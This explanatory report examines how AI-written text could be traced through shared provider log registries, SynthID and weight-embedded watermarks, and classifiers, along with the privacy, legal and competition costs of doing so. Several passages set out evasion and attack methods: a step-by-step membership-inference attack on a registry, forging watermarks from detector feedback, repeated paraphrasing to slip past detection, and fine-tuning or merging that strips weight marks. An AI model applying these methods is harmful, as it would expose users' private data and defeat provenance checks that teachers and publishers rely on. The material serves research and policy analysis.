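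The database itself is a poor model for a registry, because it covers only material that somebody has identified as terrorist content. The imaginary chat service would write 408,000 answers in about 12 seconds, and nearly all of them would be private and harmless. GIFCT's members also mostly need to catch copies of known files, such as the PDFs of attackers' manifestos whose hashes GIFCT added in 2022. An exact hash of a manifesto would not match a reworded version.

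Google's SynthID comes closer to a shared detector for AI content. It places an invisible watermark in the output of Google's models, and Google now lets other companies use it. In May 2026, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (ETV Bharat, 2026) listed OpenAI, the South Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs as new partners, alongside NVIDIA. By July, the partners also included Apple, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google opened its detector worldwide in October, with support for Apple's models to follow.

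This shared detection does not appear to cover text. ETV Bharat describes checks for images, video and audio, and Romero describes the October release as a detector for images and videos. NVIDIA uses SynthID for video. SynthID can also mark text, but Kakao is applying it to its image and video models, according to Asia Today's *카카오-구글 딥마인드, AI 생성 콘텐츠 투명성 확보위해 맞손*. Massin does not say which kinds of content the partnerships cover.

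Providers that use the same text watermarking method can still be unable to recognize each other's output. Claude's text watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, but Anthropic uses its own secret key, which Google's detector would need to recognize Claude's text. The EU's AI Act calls for interoperable marking where feasible, but sharing a method is not enough to let teachers check text from different providers with one detector.

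Watermarks can still cover some texts that no log contains. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that supported models also mark text when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The mark stays in the text even if every company deletes its copy, although heavy rewording can remove it. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organizations, including educational ones, so a college could apply for access. The college would have to check the boat essay for other providers' watermarks with each provider's own detector, if there is one.

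## Privacy, access and competition in a shared registry

Providers could afford to store and search the texts in a shared registry, but they have more reason to worry about what it would reveal about their users and business than about the cost. Searchers may also hesitate to submit confidential texts to it.

### What a yes or no reveals about a user

A chatbot's answers repeat much of what users tell it. A cover letter contains the applicant's work history, and a letter to a landlord may explain why the rent is late. Storing the answers without the prompts therefore protects users only partly.

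Krishna and colleagues warn that a search can expose private details even if it returns only a yes or no. In an attack called membership inference, an outsider can submit a guessed text and learn from the answer whether the log contains something like it.

Suppose an employee named Maria asks a chatbot for a 100-word letter requesting medical leave for chemotherapy. She then sends her employer a version that doesn't name the illness. Her manager wants to know what the illness is, and has access to a registry that reports a match when two 100-word texts share at least 75 words. The manager uses a model running on a laptop to write a similar letter with Maria's name and dates, so that the guess isn't logged. The registry reports a match.

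The manager now replaces words in the guess with nonsense, one at a time, until the answer changes to no, which means the guess is one shared word short of a match. The manager then replaces one of the nonsense words with the names of illnesses and treatments, trying each in turn. "Diabetes" and "dialysis" still produce a no, but "chemotherapy" restores the 75th shared word and produces a yes. The attack might take a few dozen queries. It works only if Maria's letter is the closest entry in the log, which her name and the dates make likely. With a shared registry, the manager doesn't need to know which chatbot she used.

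Krishna and colleagues suggest telling users not to enter sensitive information, but many people use chatbots precisely because they need help with something personal. They also suggest differential privacy, a technique that adds randomness to the answers so that they depend very little on any single entry. For a yes-or-no search, it requires

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{in log}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{yes}\mid\text{not in log})$$

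$$P(\text{no}\mid\text{not in log}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{no}\mid\text{in log})$$

Differential privacy hides whether any one entry is in the log, which a log search has to reveal. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and 1 is a common target. If recall is 90%, a logged text gets a "no" 10% of the time. With ε = 1, a text outside the log can then get a "no" at most 2.72 × 10%, or 27%, of the time. The search would therefore flag at least 73% of human-written texts, which would make it useless.

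Another of their suggestions, removing private details from the stored texts, looks more practical. If the provider deleted names and medical terms before indexing Maria's letter, the manager could not use the registry to check for them. The boat essay would lose nothing, but a news article would lose many of the names that help BM25 find it after rewording. A registry for school essays could therefore remove far more detail than one for journalism.

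### Hiding the query from the provider

The searcher's text may also be confidential. A publisher checking an unpublished novel might not want to send it to ten AI companies, especially if those companies train models on text they receive.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, solve this problem for one type of watermark. Theirs is a green-and-red watermark like the one in the 2023 experiments. A secret key and the two preceding tokens determine each token's color. Ordinarily, either the provider has to see the text or the searcher has to see the key. VOW avoids both:

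1. The provider publishes a signed record that fixes the rules of the test and a public key corresponding to its secret key, *k*.
2. The publisher's software divides the novel into overlapping groups of three tokens, removes repeats, and converts each group into a number, *h*.
3. For each group, it picks a secret random number, *r*, and sends the provider only *h* raised to the power *r*. This step is called blinding.
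4. The provider raises what it received to the power *k* and returns the result, with a proof that it used the key it had committed to.
5. The software checks the proof and cancels out *r*, which leaves *h* raised to the power *k*. From this it works out whether the group is green.
6. The software counts the green groups and runs the statistical test itself.

A toy version that keeps only the remainder after division by 23 shows why the random number cancels out. Let *h* be 3, *r* be 4 and *k* be 5. The software computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12, and sends the 12. The provider computes 12⁵, which leaves 18, and sends that back. Powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, and 4 × 3 is one more than 11, so the software can undo the fourth power by cubing. It cubes 18 and gets 13, the same as 3⁵ leaves. The provider sees only the 12, which could have come from any other possible *h* (except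 1) with a different *r*. Real systems use groups so large that nobody can feasibly work out *k*.

The provider still learns how many groups the software sent, and so roughly how long the text is. It can also see which account sent them and when. In return, the publisher gets a result that the provider cannot falsify without failing the proof, and a record that another expert can check later.

The overhead is modest. Luan and colleagues measured 62 milliseconds of computation for a 500-token text, not counting network delays, and about 13.5 times as much data traffic as the text itself, or about 24 kilobytes for a 300-word essay. VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unwatermarked ones. But it caught fewer than 10% of texts that another model had paraphrased, even at a looser threshold, so it would probably miss the reworded boat essay.

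#### Hiding a query to a log

The same method could hide a search for exact passages. The provider would apply its secret key to every run of eight words in its log, and the publisher's software would compare the resulting codes with its own. But a service that writes 3 billion answers a day, each about 375 words long, would produce roughly 15 trillion codes in two weeks. At 8 bytes each, they would take up 124 TB, far too much to send to a searcher. The codes would also be of little use for finding paraphrased text, which keeps almost no eight-word runs from the original.

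Searching by meaning needs a different technique, because VOW's codes show only whether two inputs are identical. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that detectors with other structures would need other methods. One candidate is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Cosine similarity is mostly multiplication and addition, so the provider could compare an encrypted query vector with each stored vector and get an encrypted score.

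The provider would have to compare the query with every entry in the chosen period, because skipping some would reveal what the query was about. An unencrypted search of two weeks of that service's answers would cost about 54 cents. If encrypted arithmetic were a thousand times slower (an assumption, though not an extreme one), the same search would cost about $540, and finding the highest score without decrypting the rest would add to that. A publisher might pay that much to check one valuable manuscript, but a college could not pay it for each of a thousand essays.

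BM25 would be harder to adapt because it looks words up in an index, which would reveal words from the query. Most searchers would probably have to rely on a confidentiality agreement instead, as colleges already do when they upload essays to plagiarism checkers.

### Who may search

If anyone can search a registry, a student can use it to test a reworded essay before handing it in. The student can have a private model produce one version after another until the registry finds no match. If the search catches each version with probability r, the chance that at least one of n versions gets through is

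$$1-r^n$$

| Versions tested | 90% recall | 97% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 27% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 99% | 78% |

The real figures for repeated attempts are probably lower, because an essay full of unusual names may be easy to find in every version. Even so, a search that works well on essays that were never tested against it could fail when a student has free access and keeps testing new versions.

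Krishna and colleagues argue that log search is easier to protect than other detectors. A student who downloads a classifier can test essays against it in private, but nobody outside the company can copy the log, so the provider can decide who may search and how often. Krishna and colleagues propose admitting only verified users, such as teachers who agree not to misuse the system, limiting queries from each internet address, and looking for series of similar queries.

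Verification would keep out most students, but it might not stop Maria's manager, who could have a legitimate account for checking job applications. The operator would also need to record each account's searches and be willing to close accounts. The bigger drawback of verification is that most readers could not check anything themselves. Someone who doubts a news article would have to ask a journalist or fact-checker with an account. An accused student should at least be able to see the result and request a second search through the college.

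Limiting queries per internet address is a weak defense, because a VPN gives a student a new address in seconds and hundreds of teachers on a campus may share one. A limit on each verified account would work better, with a stricter limit on queries about similar texts. At 90% recall, three attempts would give the student in the table only a 27% chance of finding a version that the search misses.

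Yes-or-no answers slow both attacks more than similarity scores would, because the attacker can't see how close each attempt came. But they hide the prompt and date, which an examiner needs to tell whether the AI wrote the text or only proofread it. A reasonable compromise would be to give teachers a yes or no, and have trained staff at the provider review the matching conversation before anyone makes an accusation.

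Private queries would weaken one of these protections. With VOW, as Luan and colleagues point out, the provider never sees the texts, so it can't recognize a series of related ones. They demonstrated the danger by using the detector's feedback to forge watermarked texts without the secret key. At each position, a program checked whether the most likely next token was green and, if it wasn't, whether the second most likely was. It used the first green token it found, or the most likely token if neither was green. All 1,000 forged texts passed as watermarked. Each took around 450 requests, so a limit on the number of evaluations per account would still stop the attack. A registry with private queries would have to rely heavily on such limits.

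### Deletion requests

Users can remove texts from a log by deleting their chats. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company permanently erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. It also removes API prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days. Each university's administrators decide how long to keep ChatGPT Edu conversations.

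European users also have a right to erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Krishna and colleagues worry that people will use this right to avoid detection, and argue that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to override deletion requests temporarily. They cite the GDPR's exceptions for freedom of expression and information, for legal claims, and possibly, in future, for legal obligations.

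Article 17 of the GDPR contains exceptions to the right to erasure, but each applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary for the stated purpose. The exception for freedom of expression can protect a newspaper that refuses to delete an accurate article about someone, but it is a poor fit for a company that keeps private chats so that teachers can check essays. The exception for legal claims covers a chat that is evidence in a dispute, but it hardly justifies keeping billions of chats that will never be involved in one. A legal obligation would be the strongest basis if European or national law required providers to keep outputs for detection, but the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content sets limits on logging.

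The GDPR requires companies to state why they collect personal data and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires, so a general right to ignore deletion requests looks hard to defend. Krishna and colleagues cite OpenAI's 30-day retention of deleted chats as a precedent, but keeping deleted chats briefly to check for abuse is much easier to justify than keeping them for a long time for an outside search service.

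A fixed retention period that users know about in advance would have a better chance. To cover a 90-day term and 30 days of marking, a provider would have to keep every text for 120 days. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a deletion request, so the provider would still need a legal basis for refusing requests due for a response before the 120 days end. Replacing deleted texts with compressed meaning hashes might help, but the hashes would probably count as personal data if the provider could link them to a person. They would also still be vulnerable to membership inference.

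### How a lawsuit reused ChatGPT's logs

Users also have to consider who else might want a log once it exists. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other news organizations also sued. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what the model had copied.

In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted, but not to Enterprise, Edu or zero data retention customers. Dataconomy's *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with the GDPR, but Judge Sidney Stein rejected the argument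 and pointed to terms of service that allowed the company to preserve data for legal reasons.

The order made OpenAI's stored record more complete, but OpenAI kept the extra data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could use, and only to meet legal obligations. A teacher trying to trace an essay could not have had that data searched, even if it contained the essay.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to save outputs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the outputs of accounts linked to dozens of websites that the newspapers had named.

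The newspapers also wanted to read conversations. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later argued that 99.99% of the requested conversations had nothing to do with the case. If that was true of the 20 million, only about 2,000 were relevant. OpenAI proposed searching the sample and handing over only the relevant conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

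The sample included prompts as well as answers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of such logs, so the sample was at most about 0.2% of them. The court protected users by requiring OpenAI to remove identifying details and by restricting what the newspapers could do with the data. But such measures are less reliable for a text like Maria's letter, because the job, dates and illness together might identify her without her name.

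On December 3, 2026, a California judge went further and ordered the release, with only narrow redactions, of ChatGPT conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Much of the material was already public and ChatGPT's answers were central to the lawsuits, so the decision doesn't mean that courts will publish ordinary users' chats. But the judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, providers will have one fewer argument for keeping logs private.

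Providers already store huge numbers of conversations for their own reasons, so the risk of exposure exists even without a shared registry. A registry would add to that risk if members kept texts longer than they otherwise would. A central pool of full texts would also let a court or a thief obtain many companies' logs from a single operator, whereas with federated search they would have to approach each provider separately.

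### What rivals could learn from one another

Providers would probably refuse to upload full texts to a central pool, partly because a rival could use the texts to train a cheaper model to imitate their best answers. A federated search that returns only yes or no would give rivals almost nothing to train on.

A shared registry could reveal who a provider's customers are. If provider B submitted product descriptions from a thousand retailers' websites and the registry found matches for 200 of the retailers in provider A's log, B would have a list of companies that probably use A's model and might be open to a better offer. B could repeat the search every month to see whether A was gaining or losing business. The coordinator could prevent this by barring AI companies from searching one another's logs, or by reporting a match without naming the provider. An examiner would still need the name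 to ask for the prompt and date, so the coordinator would have to reveal it later.

Antitrust law is another reason for providers to be careful. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe may object when rivals exchange information about customers, prices or sales, even through an intermediary. An agreement about retention could also raise antitrust concerns, because some providers attract business by promising not to store anything, and competition over privacy would end if every member agreed to give up that promise. A registry might also be unlawful if the largest companies used its fees or technical rules to keep out smaller ones.

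Cooperation is still possible. GIFCT's members already share hashes of terrorist material even though several of them compete. An AI registry would be safer if an independent operator ran it, every company could join on the same terms, and members could not see one another's query results. Each provider could also continue to set its own retention period, though this would reduce coverage.

### Who gains from joining

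Krishna and colleagues give providers three reasons to offer log search. Governments want AI text to be detectable, the logs could help a provider prove that its model did not write some harmful text, and providers already store outputs.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a missing entry clears a provider only if the log is nearly complete, and the same log can also show that its model did write the text. A working search creates a further legal problem, since a company that had built one for teachers could hardly tell a court that it had no way to search its logs. *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs for copyrighted articles. OpenAI called the allegations false and urged the judge in August to reject the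 request (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

Lost customers are probably a larger concern than storage. A provider with 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month would lose $48 million a year if 2% of them left because it had joined a registry. Storing a year of a large chat service's answers would cost about $660,000 a year. Some of those leaving would want to cheat, but others would be people like Maria, who have done nothing wrong and want to keep their letters private.

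A provider that stays out of the registry could pick up customers who leave participating providers, while still benefiting from any public trust the registry created. The first company to join therefore takes the greatest risk. Joining becomes safer as more rivals join, because departing customers have fewer services to move to, but they can always use a private model.

Providers that sell mainly to colleges and publishers have the most to gain from a shared registry, since their customers want texts to be traceable. Services for private companionship or confidential legal work have good reason to stay out, as do hosts whose main selling point is that they keep no records. Small companies may find the legal and staffing costs too high even if they support the idea.

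Large buyers could change these incentives by making registry membership a condition of their contracts. A university system with 50,000 paid accounts could offer a provider more revenue than the provider would lose from a few departing subscribers. A university could also start without a registry by keeping the conversations from its own ChatGPT Edu accounts for a term and searching only those. That would avoid most of the competition problems, but students could hide their use of AI by switching to a personal account.

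## Whether text from open-weight models can be brought into a registry

Even if every provider joined a registry, a student could write the boat essay with an open-weight model on a laptop, and no company would have a copy. Several proposals aim to make such text traceable, and they differ mainly in how much a person who controls the model can undo.

| Proposal | Texts it could reach | What the user can undo |
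|---|---|---|
| Logging by hosts | Those written on a host's servers | Nothing on that host, but the user can go elsewhere |
| Logging in local software | Those written with that software | All of it |
| Watermark in the weights | Those written with a marked model on any computer | Much of it, often by accident, by modifying the model |
| Detector supplied by the developer | Those from the developer's own model | Nothing in the detector, but the user can change the model |
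| Classifier | Any text that is long enough | Some of the traits it looks for |

### Logging by hosts and local software

A host can store and search the text its servers produce, no matter who developed the model, and the user cannot switch this off. In the imaginary college, 100 of the AI-written essays came from hosted open-weight models, and companies still had 40 of them. If hosts kept records as well as the chat apps did, they would have 80. A registry covering provider A, the rival chat apps and the hosts would then hold 700 of the 1,000 essays, up from 620 without the hosts.

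The large number of hosts makes false positives harder to control. More than 60 companies served models through OpenRouter alone in 2025. To keep the combined false positive rate at 1% over 60 logs, a coordinator might have to limit the rate for each log to about 0.017%, or one human-written text in 6,000. Searches this strict would miss more paraphrases. The coordinator could reduce the problem by querying only hosts that offered a plausible model when the student wrote the essay.

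A user can also rent a server and install a large model on it. The server company doesn't run the model, so it would have to inspect its customers' rented machines to log their texts. Renting enough memory for a model like Kimi K2 might cost $20 an hour, which an influence operation could easily afford.

Programs that run models on laptops could also save every answer, or send a hash of it to a registry. But a model file cannot log anything by itself, so a user can avoid logging by running the model in a different program. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, acknowledge that people can modify or remove the detection code in copies of open-source generators. Students with nothing to hide would be the most likely to leave the logging on. A user could also delete entries from a local log or add false ones, so the log would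 be weak evidence of whether the model produced a text.

Local logging is more useful when someone other than the user controls the computer. A college can lock the settings on the machines in an exam room, and a company can do the same with its employees' laptops. A student could voluntarily keep a chat history to show what the model contributed, though the teacher would have to trust that it was complete.

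### How a watermark can survive a download

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A separate sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Most text watermarks, including the green-and-red one in the 2023 experiments, work by changing the scores or the choice at this stage. Someone who downloads the model can use any sampling program, including one without the watermark. A host can still watermark its customers' text this way because it controls the sampling.

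A mark can survive a download only if the developer builds it into the weights, the trained parameters that produce the scores. Any ordinary sampling program then produces marked text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to do this. One is distillation, in which the developer trains the model to imitate the probabilities of a teacher model that has an ordinary watermark. The other is to edit the weights directly. GaussMark, for example, adds small random numbers to some of the weights, and its detector tests whether a text reflects those numbers.

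Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, edit only the model's last layer. By this point the model has condensed the preceding text into a list of numbers, **h**, which it multiplies by a matrix, U, to get the scores. The developer adds a second matrix, ΔW, before releasing the model:

$$\text{scores} = (U+\Delta W)\,\mathbf{h} = U\mathbf{h} + \Delta W\,\mathbf{h}$$

The last term raises the scores of the tokens on a green list. The meaning of the preceding text determines which of several fixed lists has the most influence. A paraphrase usually has a similar meaning to the original, so the same list tends to have the most influence for both.

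To test a text of T tokens, the developer runs both the marked and the original model over it and compares the probabilities that they give each token:

$$\text{LLR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t)}$$

Each probability depends on the preceding tokens. If the mark raises a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.30, that token contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A token whose probability falls from 0.20 to 0.16 contributes about −0.22. The marked model picks the favored tokens more often, so its texts have a higher average. The test works without the prompt, but the typical score of unmarked text depends on the text's source. As with log search, the developer must set the threshold by testing human-written texts.

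The developer must keep the original U secret, since anyone with both versions could calculate ΔW or use the unmarked model. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the method for models whose original weights are already public.

### How well the marks last

People who download models often change them for reasons unrelated to detection. They compress them to save memory, fine-tune them for a particular task, or merge them, combining the parameters of several models to get the abilities of each. Gloaguen and colleagues tested what these changes do to marks in Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They generated 100 texts of 200 tokens in each condition. The table shows the percentage of texts that the detectors caught at a 5% false positive rate.

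| Change to the model | Distilled green-list mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| Compression to 4 bits per parameter | 98–99 | 95–97 |
| Removal of half the parameters | 98–100 | 91–97 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50 | 68 |
| Long fine-tuning on math problems | 55 | 66 |
| Long fine-tuning on general web text | 22 | 29 |

(The ranges cover several compression or removal methods.)

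A detector that guessed at random would catch 5% of the texts at this false positive rate. After long fine-tuning on web text, the detector is only about four times as likely to find the distilled mark in the marked model's text as in human-written text, compared with 20 times before fine-tuning. The figures for fine-tuning on math come from tests on general text. The mark was weaker still on math text, so fine-tuning seems to weaken it most in the subject the user trains the model on.

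Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, offer a mathematical account of why some changes do more damage than others. Let d be the amount that the watermark adds to each token's score, and r the amount that a later modification adds. The average evidence per token then changes by approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}(d,r)$$

where the covariance is taken over the tokens that the marked model might choose next. Compression causes small errors that probably have little to do with d, so the covariance is close to zero. Training on human-written text favors the tokens that people use, whether or not they are green. This probably works against the watermark and makes the covariance negative.

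The same researchers tested OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. After 8-bit compression or the removal of 30% of the parameters, the detector still identified 85.6% to 94.8% of the texts. After brief fine-tuning, it identified only 28.8% for Llama and 11.6% for Mistral. The texts were only 64 tokens long, and evidence accumulates with length, so detection would probably be better on a whole essay.

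Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp on 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. It detected at least 99% of the unaltered texts. After another model paraphrased them, OpenStamp detected 90.7% for Llama and 79.1% for Mistral, compared with about 60% for a distilled mark. They also fine-tuned the marked Llama model to follow instructions, a common step in making a chatbot. OpenStamp then detected every continuation of a news article, but only 69.9% of answers to instructions. The 69.9% figure is more relevant to the boat essay, because the student asked the model a question.

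#### Merged models

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026) reports that more than 40,000 merged models are publicly available on Hugging Face. The developers of BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, merged models repeatedly while building it. A watermark that disappears after merging would therefore be missing from text generated by many people who never tried to remove it.

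Scharff and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its mark when merged. At each training step, they temporarily averaged the model with its unmarked original in random proportions, then adjusted the model so that the average would produce marked text. They later fine-tuned one copy on German and another on math, then merged the two in equal parts. The table gives the percentage of texts detected at a 1% false positive rate.

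| Model and language or subject of the text | Ordinary distilled mark | Mark trained to survive merging |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change, German | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| After German fine-tuning, German | 14.0 | 17.1 |
| After math fine-tuning, math | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| After merging both, German | 21.6 | 70.4 |
| After merging both, math | 8.3 | 53.0 |
| After merging both, English | 34.8 | 47.0 |

The new training helped a lot with merging but hardly at all with fine-tuning alone. Oddly, the merged model had a stronger mark than either fine-tuned model. The two rounds of fine-tuning may have damaged the mark in different ways, so that averaging the models reduced the damage.

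Training a model on much more marked text may help the mark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on about 9 billion tokens of marked text instead of the usual 40 million. After long fine-tuning on web text, 63% of the model's output was still detected at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 47% after the usual amount of training. Training a current model on that much marked text would cost far more. Scharff and colleagues also credit a method called PRO with making marks more resistant to fine-tuning.

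Another approach, by Xu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train the model and its detector together. Gloaguen and colleagues tried it but could not reach adequate text quality, and Bakshi and colleagues got either repetitive text or very low detection rates.

#### Loss of quality

Scharff and colleagues' mark lowered the Llama model's score from 68.8% to 67.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 85.0% to 81.9% on grade-school math problems. It also raised the perplexity of the model's English text from 3.8 to 5.7. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another model to predict, and a value of 4 is like choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Bakshi and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on three benchmarks with OpenStamp.

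These losses are small, but they could matter to a developer whose rivals release unmarked models. A user choosing between two similar models has little reason to pick the one that is slightly worse at math and produces text that is easier to detect.

### Using a mark in a registry

The coordinator of a federated search could send the boat essay to developers' watermark detectors as well as to providers' logs. A positive result would suggest that a watermarked model, or a model derived from it, wrote the essay. It would not show the prompt, the date or the user, so an examiner could not check these details as they could with a log entry.

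One advantage of a watermark over a log is that an accuser cannot plant a match by asking a model to paraphrase an honest student's essay, because only the paraphrase carries the mark. An essay that a model has only proofread should also contain little of the mark, because correcting a few commas leaves most of the student's word choices alone.

As with log search, false positives can outnumber real detections when watermarked text is rare. In an example from Phan and colleagues, 0.1% of a million documents carry a watermark. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate correctly flags 900 of these documents and wrongly flags 999 others. Many open-weight models each account for only a tiny share of the texts that a college or newspaper receives, so a positive result for one of them would need supporting evidence.

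### A detector as a condition of release

Knott and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want the law to require developers to demonstrate a reliable detector for a model's text before the public can use the model. Developers would also have to offer the detector to the public as a closed-source tool. Knott and colleagues expect AI text to become harder to tell from human text, which will make detection harder for outsiders who study only the text. Developers have other options because they can build in a watermark or keep a log. The law would let them choose the method, since people will find ways around any one method.

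They also argue that developers have their own reasons to want detectors. Models can deteriorate if developers train them indiscriminately on AI-generated text, so developers benefit from being able to filter it out.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot meet the condition with a log and would probably need to put a mark in the weights. The group's original proposal relied on most open models being modifications of a few well-known ones. If those core models had detectors from the start, and their licenses required anyone who modified them to keep detection working, much of the field could comply. Developers might also make the detection code hard to remove, and regulators could watch for any model that became popular.

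A license would probably influence companies that sell a product based on the model. It would do little to stop a student or a covert influence operation, because nobody would see them break it. Even a company that wanted to comply could weaken the mark by fine-tuning the model for its customers, and would then have to restore the mark or supply a new detector.

Knott and colleagues accept that enforcement is harder for open models, and they recommend that governments prevent the open release of new frontier (most capable) models. Members of the group take the same side in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, though they grant that supporters of open weights have interesting arguments. A rule covering only frontier models would have a limited effect on the gap in coverage, because a model small enough to run on a laptop can already write a school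 essay.

#### Objections to the condition

Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. CopyCop probably used versions of Llama 3, and a new rule would not change the copies on its servers. The rule would become more useful as older models became outdated, but people could still use those models for simple texts for many years.

Developers in other countries may ignore the rule. Many leading open-weight models come from China, and a European or American regulator has limited power over a developer with no business in its territory. The regulator could still put pressure on local hosts and model-sharing sites. Knott and colleagues expect European rules to have some effect elsewhere because large companies may release the same generator everywhere. This would work especially well for a mark in the weights, since it would be in the file wherever people downloaded it. But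 a developer could also publish an unmarked version, which Europeans could download.

Small developers might struggle to pay the costs, and Knott and colleagues think governments could help. Scharff and colleagues marked an 8-billion-parameter model with about six hours of training on eight graphics processors, which would cost around $100 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. Proving that the detector is reliable and running it for years would cost much more. OpenStamp requires running two versions of the model for every check, and if the developer closed, someone else would have to take over the secret weights.

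The hardest question is how to define reliable detection. If a regulator required marks to remain detectable after ordinary fine-tuning, none of those tested in these experiments would clearly pass, and the rule would amount to a ban on releasing open weights. Several would pass if the regulator tested only the unmodified model, but the detectors would miss much of the text from modified versions. The EU's AI Act requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, which leaves the standard open to dispute.

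### The case for private use

Many people run models privately for good reasons. Maria could have written her request for medical leave with a model running on her laptop, and her manager would have found no registry entry. A lawyer can summarize a client's confidential documents without sending them to another company, and a journalist can do the same with material from a source. The court orders for ChatGPT logs give people a concrete reason to prefer a model that leaves no copy with a provider. Someone living under a government that monitors online services may have a much stronger reason.

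Access to the weights also lets people adapt a model to their needs. The developers of BgGPT could train existing models further for Bulgarian without waiting for a large company to do it. Researchers benefit too, since all the experiments on weight watermarks described here used models that anyone can download. A ban on open release would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer's watermark works.

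Restrictions would impose these burdens on everyone, while a determined deceiver could keep using an older model. A general ban is therefore hard to justify as a way to trace essays and articles, although governments may have other reasons to restrict the most dangerous models. Compulsory logging on private computers seems even worse, because it would intrude on honest users' privacy and miss anyone who replaced the software.

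A mark in the weights intrudes much less on privacy. The text stays on the user's computer, and nobody can test it unless the user shares it or someone else obtains it. Some people would still object to a hidden signal that reveals their use of AI, so developers should at least disclose the mark. Voluntary marking seems worth encouraging for future models, as long as examiners do not treat a missing mark as evidence of human authorship.

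### Classifiers as a fallback

If a text has neither a log entry nor a watermark, an examiner can only look for traits that AI prose tends to have. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such inherent traits fingerprints, to distinguish them from watermarks. A classifier that looks for these traits needs no cooperation from the developer, so it can at least be tried on a private model's output.

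Classifiers may do worse on text from models that weren't represented in their training data. In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's classifier detected far fewer of the reworded answers from Meta's open-weight OPT-13B than from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This is one comparison of old models, and the difference may have other causes. A college should still test a classifier on several current open-weight models, including fine-tuned ones, before relying on a detection rate measured mainly on ChatGPT.

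Results on detecting paraphrased text vary widely. Rewording did not weaken Fast-DetectGPT in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, but rewording by GPT-5 weakened every detector tested in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*. Newer models may also write more like people. Mikros cites a Japanese study in which text from OpenAI's o1 was closer to human writing than text from the earlier GPT-4o.

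Open weights help with both detection and evasion. An examiner who suspects a particular model can download it and calculate how probable it finds each word of the essay, which is often impossible with a closed model. But a user can also change the model. Knott and colleagues cite the point that any known difference between AI and human text can be used to train a generator to avoid it.

Mikros also warns of high false positive rates for people writing in a second language. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of essays are AI-written and a classifier catches 70% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, a flagged essay has a 79% chance of being AI-written. If it wrongly flags 5% of human-written essays by second-language writers, that chance falls to 42% for a flagged essay from that group. A college should measure these rates for each group before it uses a classifier in a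 misconduct case.

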